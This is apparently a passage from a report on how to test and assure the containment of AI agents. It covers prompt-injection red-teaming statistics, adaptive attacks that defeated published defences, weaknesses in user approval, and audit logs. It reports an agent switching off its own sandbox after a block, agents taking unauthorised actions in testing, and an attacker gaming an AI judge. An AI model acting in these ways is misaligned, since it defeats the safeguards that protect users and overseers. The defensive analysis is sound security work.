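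The top claim already assumes that an attacker chooses every action, so only tests of a hijacked agent give direct evidence about containment. Many published results instead measure how often attackers hijack the model, and vendors quote these rates as evidence of security.

### What 1,000 failed attacks can show

The limit of about 3 in *n* for fuzzing also applies to attacks on a model, and it comes from a short calculation. Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one attack doesn't affect the next. The probability that all *n* attacks fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that a clean test leaves plausible, we look for the *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

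(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty tests of 1,000 trials would come out clean.

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
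| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 3 million | One in a million | 0.01% |

A large software company may be able to afford three million trials. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, ran 100 automated attacks on web-browsing agents for about $10. At that price, three million would cost about $300,000. It is harder to make the trials resemble what attackers will do.

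Saban's main experiment shows how much a clean result can depend on the details of the test. He wrote attack texts by hand, following descriptions in earlier papers, and tried them on agents doing multi-step web tasks. None of 140 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded. Saban gives an upper bound of 2.60% on the success rate, slightly above 3/140 (2.14%), because he allows a 2.5% chance that the bound is too low instead of 5%.

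Before exclusions, two attacks succeeded in 158 runs. Both were on a banking task where the correct balance had changed during the experiment, and Saban excluded all runs on that task. The exclusion seems reasonable, but keeping those runs would raise the upper bound on the attack success rate to about 4.5%.

An attack can also fail because the agent is too incompetent to carry it out. In one group of 40 attack runs, the agents completed the user's task in only 28. Even if no attack succeeded in those 28 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) therefore measures how often agents complete the user's task as well as how often attacks succeed.

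The same two models did much worse when Saban tested them as coding agents that load skill files. The most effective malicious files succeeded in all 40 runs against Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. His upper bound for web browsing therefore doesn't apply to an agent that installs add-ons.

### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calculation

As with fuzzing, the 3/*n* rule fails when an attacker doesn't choose at random. If one wording in 10,000 always hijacks a particular model and the others never do, a tester who tries 1,000 random wordings has a 90% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it will put it in every invoice and succeed every time.

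An attacker can also learn from each failed attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used methods that do this to attack twelve published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences aim to stop prompt injection, and others aim to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

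The researchers' automated attacks worked in a loop. A program wrote hostile text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the most promising attempts to produce new ones. In one version, an AI model received rewards for successful attacks and gradually learned to write better ones. In another, an AI model rewrote the best texts found so far. A third used the target model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

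| Kind of defence | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign trains a model to ignore injected commands | 96% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard looks for injected text | 71%; above 90% for three similar detectors |
| Hidden check | MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its tool calls | 76%; 95% when the attacker knew the design |

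Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of attacks from fixed lists, and MetaSecAlign 2%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

These figures don't estimate how often an attack would compromise a household's agent. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers had plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They also used different benchmarks for different defences.

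The study is not evidence that containers are equally weak, because all twelve defences it tested depend on how a model responds to text and a firewall rule does not. But its lesson about testing applies to containers too. Nasr and colleagues write that an experiment can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that this means little unless the testers tried hard to break it.

### One model, several success rates

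Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 range from 0.5% to 63%, because testers used different attacks and counted success differently.

The 0.5% comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, eight of which involved agents that worked through a screen. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate was highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

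The competition counted every attempt, including early experiments that participants never submitted for judging. Across all models, successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so they were more likely to submit attacks that looked promising.

The result also depends on how the test defines success. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. An agent that emailed someone's private data to a stranger and then mentioned it would often have counted as resisting the attack. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the concealment rule lowers the measured success rate, and a more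 skilled attacker could do better, so the figures are not a firm upper bound.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives much higher figures from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

If those attempts had been independent, a 4.7% success rate would have given the attacker a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The observed figures were lower, which suggests that some scenarios resist almost every attack while others fail within a few. The average doesn't show this difference, which an attacker can exploit by choosing the weak scenarios.

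Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent by giving an attacker 100 attempts in each environment. It reported the share of individual attempts that succeeded, which was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds is far higher than 1.4%.

### Computer-use results in 2026

Benchmarks for computer-use agents become outdated quickly. OS-Harm and RedTeamCUA, both from 2025, tested whether injected text could misdirect such agents. Saban reports that RedTeamCUA's attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. He also reports that in Anthropic's browser test, the attack success rate fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for its successor, Sonnet 4.6. A year-old result can therefore make a current model look much worse than it is. It can also be impossible to check. Saban planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet,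 a common target in earlier papers, but Anthropic had already withdrawn it.

Newer benchmarks let the attacker adapt. *Conartist* (2026) reuses RedTeamCUA's framework for agents that work through a screen, and adds 80 tasks and 576 attacks for the OpenClaw agent. One of its methods divides the attacker's goal into steps that each look harmless. Gray Swan planned to repeat its competition quarterly with new scenarios and models, and AI companies now report results based on its attacks.

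The table compares results from system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe how they tested a model. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and the Opus 5 figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the rest.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
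| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent working through a screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent working through a screen | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards; 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Gray Swan's attacks on coding, tool-using and screen-based agents | 15 | 8.5% with safeguards |
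| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's automated attacker, using text in outside content | 1 | 0.21% |

Newer models have done better in the Gray Swan test. The attack success rate fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for its successor, Astra, and from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. But an average across several kinds of agent can hide large differences between them. In the Opus 4.6 results, attacks on the coding agent always failed, while most attacks on the screen-based agent eventually succeeded. Astra's 8.5% combines both kinds of agent, so it doesn't show how well Astra would resist attacks while operating a Windows desktop.

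Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from competitions earlier in the year, so no attacker used the 15 attempts to watch Astra respond and change the wording. In Nasr and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a fixed list, the kind of test that had made MetaSecAlign look secure.

OpenAI's rate of 0.21% is also limited because OpenAI used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both to train Astra to resist injection and to measure how well it did. Astra may therefore resist GPT-Red better than it resists other attackers. Its improvement in Gray Swan's test suggests that some of its resistance carries over to them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that OpenAI's percentages measure success in its test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

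Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

The results can also depend on the model's settings. In Anthropic's tests of models without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time with extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and 17.8% of the time without it. For Opus 5 the rates were 3.70% and 4.30%, so the setting made little difference.

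The attacker's goal can matter even more. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares fixed-goal attacks to attacks whose goal stays close to the user's task, such as getting an agent to pay the wrong amount on a bill. On the AgentDojo benchmark, fixed-goal attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.8% of the time on one attempt. Attacks that aimed for an incorrect result close to the task succeeded 13.7% of the time on one attempt and 32.4% within three. For Claude Opus 5, the corresponding rates were 0.7%, 3.4% and 7.5%. These tests covered tool use, not agents working through a screen. They suggest that a low success rate for dramatic attacks, such as stealing a password, does not rule out a much higher one for attacks that cause errors a user may not notice.

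### Designing a test of the container

Testers can check containment without hijacking the model by using scripts in its place, as in an exfiltration test. In Zhang's threat model, the attacker can similarly control the model's output.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the agent in one virtual machine and its access checks in another. The file and network rules must hold even if an attacker has escaped the agent's sandbox and taken over the kernel of the agent's virtual machine. Testers can examine other products in the same way, by giving the attacker control of each inner layer in turn and testing the next one. Testers who had started with full control inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine could have found its writable connection to the Mac's files without first discovering a flaw in the Linux kernel.

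The team should write down what counts as a break-out before testing starts. For the invoice agent, this could be a changed file outside the policy, a program running outside the container, or the contents of a marked file appearing on the tester's server. Ordinary software can check all three. Using an AI model as the judge is riskier. Nasr and colleagues found that such judges can be fooled, and that one of their automated attackers learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase, without achieving its goal. The team should also write down when to exclude a run. Otherwise it has to decide whether a success counts after seeing it, as Saban did with the banking task.

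Testers need to know how the defence works. Automated attacks on the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. A real attacker can buy a copy of Windows and study it for months, so a team with two weeks should not have to spend that time guessing what the access policy contains. For an agent that uses MXC, the vendor should give testers the policy, the runtime's source code and the exact Windows build.

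A red-team report should state the attackers' skills and their budget in hours, money and attempts. Saban's automated attacker had at most five attempts at each combination of task and attack, and he acknowledges that a better-trained attacker with many more attempts might succeed. A containment team could report, for example, that four kernel specialists worked for six weeks and tried AI-assisted searches. Readers would learn much more from that than from the number of scripts the specialists ran.

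The number of scripts is a poor measure because containers behave more consistently than models. A model may ignore an instruction 99 times and follow it on the hundredth attempt, whereas Windows will usually handle the same file request the same way every time, apart from flaws that depend on timing. Repeating a blocked request 1,000 times therefore adds little, and 3/*n* would give a meaningless upper bound. The team should instead vary the tools, services, file types and network routes that its requests use. Zhang similarly notes that a denied request is evidence only that the runtime blocked that particular action.

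Some of the testers should come from outside the vendor, but their skill matters more than their number. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the competition's results. Thousands of entrants in a public contest could still miss a break-out if none of them understands the Windows kernel.

The vendor should also publish the failures. Saban examined six earlier red-teaming papers and found that four had tested models that were no longer available and had not released the exact attack texts, so nobody can repeat those experiments. But publishing every working attack would help criminals. As a compromise, Gray Swan shared attacks on each company's models with that company, gave the full set to the British and American institutes, and published 95 attacks that worked against one open model but not against any of the closed ones. A vendor that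 has fixed a break-out can publish the assumption that failed, the affected versions and a test that other researchers can run on the new version.

### When a clean result counts

Red-teaming is most useful for finding defeaters. A single break-out refutes the top claim for that configuration, however rarely the team succeeds. The vendor can then fix the flaw and look for similar ones.

A clean result deserves weight only if the team would probably have found a flaw had one existed. Saban checked his method by running it on older models, where it did record some successes. A containment team could check its testers by giving them a copy of the product with several kinds of planted flaws. If they miss most of them, their failure to break the real product means little. Finding most of them would be encouraging, although planted flaws may be easier to find than unknown ones.

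The pace of discovery also helps show whether more attacks remain to be found. In Gray Swan's competition, successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of them. A vendor whose testers are still finding break-outs in the last week of a test should expect more, even if it has fixed all the known ones.

It is reasonable to publish low hijacking rates, because they let people compare models under the same conditions, and a real reduction means fewer victims of attacks that a container would allow. But a low rate can't support the top claim or show that a model will behave well in untested situations. When OpenAI planted tempting shortcuts beside very difficult hacking problems, Astra never attacked the shortcuts, while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI warns that Astra's result doesn't establish that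 it would respect every limit in real use, because the test covered only two planted services.

A vendor can still make a narrower claim about its model if it states the conditions. OpenAI could say that, with safeguards enabled, Gray Swan's recorded attacks had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, averaged across scenarios. "More than 99% resistant to prompt injection" would also be true of Astra in OpenAI's own test, but it omits the attacker, the number of attempts and the kind of agent.

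## Can user approval and activity logs count as safeguards?

A container that lets an agent email a tax form to an accountant may also let a compromised agent send the form to a fraudster. As a last check, vendors often have the user approve each email before it goes out, and they keep a log so that the user can see later what the agent did. Under premise 5 of the containment argument, a safeguard that depends on people counts only at a stated success rate. The vendor therefore has to know how often users would refuse to approve an email to the fraudster.

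### What an approval has to achieve

To stop the theft, the user has to see the actual recipient and attachment, understand what sending them would do, be able to refuse, and get approval requests rarely enough to read them properly.

A compromised agent may be able to write the approval request that the user sees. If the request says "Send form to accountant" and the agent then gives the mail program a different address, the user has approved a different action from the one the agent took. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email. The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation for one email, but the server that issues permissions had no record of a confirmation. Zhao concludes that the confirmation shows only that the window logged an event under the user's account. Sometimes no request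 appears. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, although they had selected "Needs approval".

An approval request can be accurate and still give the user very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

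Users cannot always refuse an agent's action, and a refusal does not always stop the agent. Michael and Roesner could not approve or deny the actions of ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser. Claude Cowork let them grant access to a folder, but they found no way within the app to revoke that access for the session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another route after a refusal because developers design them to. Its participants also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

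### How often do people refuse?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Neither figure measures how many dangerous requests users approved. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a user with perfect judgement would still approve 99.9% of all prompts.

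In a more informative, controlled experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them less careful. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have worked differently from the others, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published the results to promote an alternative to manual approval.

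Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in software, a group closer to the owners of home PCs. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time.

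Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Comparing this group with the others isn't entirely fair, because participants who chose "never" did not see the actions they had ruled out, and Yan assigned all the later recruits to this group. Participants reported feeling in control under every design, including the one that blocked the least. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly found that users often don't notice lapses in their oversight. A vendor therefore can't use satisfaction surveys as evidence that approval works.

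Neither refusal rate applies directly to a household with an agent on Windows. The coding testers read technical commands, while Yan's participants read plain descriptions in a session of about 11 minutes and faced no attacker. Approval also varied greatly with the kind of action. When participants decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% approved a public post about the user's travels. Still, the two studies give a vendor good reason not to assume that users will refuse nearly every harmful request.

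### When the attacker chooses the moment

Even a well-measured average could overstate the protection from user approval, because a compromised agent chooses when to ask. It could make 50 harmless requests before the harmful one, so that the user is already approving prompts without reading them.

The agent could also ask for approval repeatedly. If users refused 60% of harmful requests and each decision were independent, a user would refuse three in a row about 22% of the time (0.6³), and the attacker would succeed the other 78%. In practice, a first refusal might make the user suspicious, but limiting repeated requests would be more dependable than relying on that suspicion.

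Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, so some users never see an approval prompt. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across all sessions, and users refused 13.6% of those in the other sessions, approval would stop only about 10% of dangerous commands.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, an AI model that judges each action. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the documents the agent has read, so text hidden in an invoice cannot reach it directly. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

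The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier is a model judging another model's actions, so its results are evidence about prevention, not containment.

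Combining the classifier with human approval would have helped less than one would expect from their separate results. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the testers and the classifier had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have refused about 16.

### The trust prompt in five coding assistants

Some products ask the user to trust a whole project folder instead of approving each action. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code* describes an October 2026 study by the company Forever Security of the browsers inside five coding assistants. An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile. These vendors had relaxed that rule so that the agent could preview a project or read a page, and Forever found a way past the remaining limits in each product:

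| Product | Assumption that failed | Effect | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A page's visible content matches what the agent reads | One keypress could run a program with the user's full rights | Cursor released a fix on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A page reports its own address truthfully | A fake sign-in form appeared under GitHub's address | GitHub released a fix on 13 October, before Forever had filed a report |
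| VS Code | The limit on a local page covers everything the page starts | Opening one file exposed the rest of the disk | Microsoft declined the report; no fix by 29 October |
| Claude Desktop | The same as for VS Code | The same as for VS Code | Anthropic declined Forever's report but accepted one from another company |
| Codex | A local page needs no folder limit | The same as for VS Code | OpenAI had not replied to Forever; no fix by 29 October |

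Help Net Security does not list Claude Desktop among the products that were still vulnerable. This suggests that Anthropic has fixed it, but the site gives no date for a fix.

Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports because they expected developers to reject a malicious project at Workspace Trust, the prompt where developers choose whether to trust a project folder. This position is reasonable because a developer who trusts a project will often run its code, which can usually read the developer's files without any help from a browser. A vendor that accepted every such theft as a flaw in its product would have to make it safe to run programs from strangers.

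However, VS Code and Claude Desktop already restricted local pages to the project folder. Their designers evidently wanted some limit to remain after the developer trusted the project, and the attack broke it. The developer clicked to open what looked like a financial report and had no reason to think this would expose login keys.

Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, says that an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He gives no measurement, but a vendor that relies on the prompt would need one under premise 5. Anthropic's decisions were also hard to reconcile, since it declined a report that Forever filed on 23 July and accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day, though the two reports may have differed in their details.

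More seriously, when the sandbox blocked the command in the attack on Cursor, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack depended on the model and did not always work. But if an agent can turn off its own sandbox, the user's approval may be the only protection left.

### What a tamper-evident log can prove

A tamper-evident log links its entries so that later changes show. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. In simplified form, the fingerprint of entry *i* is:

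*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *i*, *eᵢ*)

Here *H* is the hash function, *eᵢ* is the content of the entry, and *hᵢ*₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. Suppose entry 42 records that the agent uploaded a tax return. If an attacker rewrites the entry to hide the upload, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 43. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that recalculates the chain and reports the first break.

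An attacker who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. The latest fingerprint therefore needs a copy outside the attacker's reach, such as on a separate online service. Otherwise, malware with administrator rights on a home PC might rewrite both the log and the program that checks it.

The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) excludes completeness from its logging system's goals. In another of Zhao's invented examples, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway recorded four. Zhao also cites an experiment that introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent runtime's records. A hash chain over the runtime's own log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the runtime revealed all 28. A useful log therefore has to come from something the agent's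 actions must pass through, such as Windows or the mail service.

Even a complete log is not equally useful for attribution, detection and prevention. Attribution means establishing who acted. A separate agent account helps because Windows can record that the agent, not the user, opened the tax return. In Zhao's example, the extra email might not have come from the agent, because a person could have used the same email account.

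Detection requires someone to read the log and recognise the problem, and few households have anyone who does this. The log entry may also look harmless. Docker Sandboxes, for example, logged the theft of a key as an ordinary permitted connection.

A log doesn't prevent anything by itself. A user can learn from it which passwords to change or which photographs to restore from a backup, but it can't undo the theft of a tax return. Logs can also become another store of private data. aiAuthZ reduces this risk by encrypting the details of each entry and erasing them after a set period, while keeping the fingerprints so that the chain can still be checked.

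### What home users can inspect on Windows

Microsoft's goals for agents on Windows include making all their actions observable and distinguishable from the user's, and having users approve all requests for their data and all actions taken. Under Microsoft's principles, agents must also be able to produce logs, Windows should be able to verify their actions with a tamper-evident audit log, and users should be able to review a plan and monitor it as it runs.

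Microsoft said that the agent in the Copilot Actions preview "may request" further approval for sensitive steps, but did not specify which steps or whether Windows would enforce the request. Users could also choose to always allow access to personal folders, which departs from the goal of having them approve every request for data.

Approving every action would also be impractical. Yan's participants took 142 seconds on average to make 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that rate, a user would spend about 26 minutes approving a task with 200 actions, and would probably stop reading the requests carefully long before the end.

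In the preview, home users could watch an agent work, take over from it, and use a settings page to change its file access and connectors. A folder's access settings also showed whether the agent's account could use the folder. These controls cover what the agent is doing now and what it is allowed to do. Microsoft's instructions for consumers do not describe a record of an agent's past actions or a way to check whether anyone has altered such a record. Microsoft does not appear to have released the tamper-evident audit log to home users.

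### Where approval adds protection

Approval is most useful for rare actions that the user can't undo, such as paying a new recipient or sending a tax return to someone for the first time. The container and backups can handle most routine file changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action is reversible, which would help users recognise the few that deserve attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may pay more attention to less routine decisions, though someone can reject a plan because it is poor, without noticing any danger.

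A trusted part of the system, outside the agent's control, has to display the approval request. It should take the recipient and file from the operation it is about to carry out, not from the agent's description, and then carry out only that operation. The policy in Zhao's example ties each approval to a recipient and the fingerprint of an attachment, so an agent that swaps the file needs a new approval. One approval can cover several documents for the same recipient, which reduces the number of prompts.

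An accurate prompt can still leave the user unable to judge the request. If a fraudulent invoice contains the fraudster's bank details, the trusted window will correctly show an account number that means nothing to the user. A warning that the user has never paid this account before would be easier to act on. The vendor could measure the warning's effect by adding a fraudulent payment to otherwise normal sessions with home users and counting how many refuse it. The vendor could then cite the refusal rate in its assurance case, but only for payments of this kind.

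## Who checks the evidence at release and after each update?

If a vendor has measured how often home users refuse a fraudulent payment, the figure holds only while the warning stays the same. Other test results depend on similar conditions. Premise 6 of the containment argument is that the system that runs is the one the testers examined. But a home PC rarely stays as it was on the day of a test, because Microsoft normally updates Windows every month, agents and connectors change on their own schedules, and the owner installs other software.

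### How a test result goes out of date

MXC changed a great deal in its first few months. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* describes an early preview whose session containers had no interactive desktop. The session containers in the October release had one. A reviewer who tested only the preview's sessions would not know what an agent can do through the windows of ordinary apps.

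Two PCs can also differ on the same day. In the preview, some PCs applied MXC's file rules through a weaker fallback. An owner may install a program for every account or start synchronising Documents with a cloud service. A remote connector can change without any change to the PC.

Testing every combination is impractical, because four versions of Windows, three container types and ten optional connectors give 4 × 3 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288 configurations. Testers can choose a much smaller set in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Testing that set finds faults caused by one setting or by two in combination, but it can miss faults that need more conditions. One of Forshaw's bypasses of Administrator Protection needed five Windows behaviours at once.

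Testers also have to check that the set-up matches its description. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions during training or testing. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that the instructions given to Anthropic's models described an offline simulation, but the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner.

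### Which change should trigger which test?

A vendor can attach to each piece of evidence a list of the components it depended on. If *D*(*e*) is that list for evidence *e*, and *C* is the set of components that a change affects, the evidence survives the change only when the two sets have nothing in common:

*D*(*e*) ∩ *C* = ∅

Otherwise somebody has to repeat the test. A leak test, for example, depends on the network rules, the agent's tools and the folders it can open. A new connector therefore cancels the result, while a new colour scheme does not. Applied to the premises, the rule gives a minimum list of tests:

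| Change | Premises to test again | Minimum tests |
|---|---|---|
| Windows update | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Forbidden requests from inside the container; all known break-outs; a check of which enforcement method the PC uses; a leak test |
| New access policy or default setting | 2 and 4 | A permission audit; a leak test |
| New version of the agent's runtime | 1, 2, 4 and 5 | A list of every tool and the identity it runs under; a permission audit; a leak test; a check that approval requests show the real operation |
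| New or changed connector or skill | 1, 2 and 4 | The same list and audit for the new tools; a leak test through each service they reach |
| Program installed for everyone, or folder moved to the cloud | 2 and 4 | A comparison of the agent's access before and after; a leak test |
| Redesigned approval request | 5 | A new measurement of how often users refuse |
| New AI model in the agent | None, if testers already controlled every action | Hijacking tests for any separate claim about the model |

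A new model released outside the product can matter more than a new model in the agent, because attackers can use it to search for escapes. Claude Mythos Preview's results in Marchand and colleagues' container benchmark are a good reason to repeat the search for escapes when a much stronger model goes on sale, even if the product hasn't changed.

The rule works only if the list of what each result depends on is complete. If nobody recorded that a result depended on Windows Search, an update to Windows Search won't trigger a new test.

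If kernel specialists need six weeks to attack a container and Windows changes every month, the build they started with will be out of date before they finish. A vendor can run automated tests after every update, repeat the specialists' testing at fixed intervals, and state the date and build of the latest round. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until the system is retired, and they cite an older criticism of safety cases that become "shelf-ware".

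Software on a home PC could make a final check each time before starting an agent. It would compare the Windows build and the policy with a list of tested versions, try a few forbidden operations, and refuse to start the agent if any succeeded. American security agencies advise AI laboratories to do something similar after an incident, confirming that logging, network allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and other containment layers work before restarting agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

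### What a Common Criteria evaluation covers

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating product security. The vendor writes a security target, which specifies the exact product, the threats it should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and the functions to test. An independent laboratory then checks the product against that document.

Microsoft's (2025) security target covers several server products, the Enterprise, Pro, Education and IoT Enterprise editions of Windows 11 24H2, and the Enterprise edition of 23H2, with all critical updates up to 1 July 2025. It doesn't list Windows Home. The evaluated software predates both agent workspace, which Microsoft announced in October 2025, and MXC, which it announced in June 2026. The main requirements come from a standard profile for operating systems dated September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

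Some of the evaluation is still relevant to agents. One of the four threats listed in the profile is an attacker who compromises an application and uses it to send malformed input to the operating system. A hijacked agent in a process container is in much the same position. The profile also requires access controls that let users keep files private from other users of the same PC, which is the separation that agent workspace relies on. An evaluation against these requirements would give premise 3 some support, but it would not examine how MXC turns a policy into restrictions.

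The profile's assumptions suit a company better than a household. They describe an administrator who isn't careless and a user who follows the organisation's security policy, although the profile accepts that malicious software could act as the user. Administrators must also follow Microsoft's configuration guide to keep a PC in its evaluated state, and few home PC owners will have read it.

A later security target could include agent containers. The vendor decides which product and functions to submit, so a buyer who sees a certificate should first check whether the evaluation covered the feature in question.

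### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes some security checks compulsory for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It takes effect in stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, a vendor that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These duties also apply to products that were already on sale.
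- From 11 December 2027, vendors must assess the risks of their products, ship them with secure default settings and without known exploitable flaws, and test them regularly. They must also repair flaws without delay and, in most cases, provide security updates for at least five years.

The act classes operating systems as "important" products. Makers may assess their own systems if they fully apply recognised European standards or certification schemes. Otherwise, an outside body must do it. Hypervisors and container runtime systems belong to a stricter class that always needs outside assessment. MXC does a similar job to a container runtime, but the act classifies a product by its core function, so Windows with MXC inside it may still count as an operating system.

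Products on sale before December 2027 are subject to the main duties only if the vendor later makes a substantial modification. A security patch normally doesn't count as one, but an update that changes a product's intended purpose or increases its risk can. Adding an agent that opens files and sends email might meet that test, though regulators would have to decide.

The act sets general requirements, such as limiting the attack surface and preventing unauthorised access, but doesn't define what containment of an agent has to achieve. Vendors must keep their test reports for the authorities but don't have to publish them, so home users may not be able to see the evidence.

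### NIST's unfinished guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing voluntary guidance on agents. In January 2026, it requested information on how to assess an agent's security and whether developers can constrain the environment it runs in, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*. NIST had already found in its own hijacking experiments that evaluations need to adapt to anticipate unknown weaknesses.

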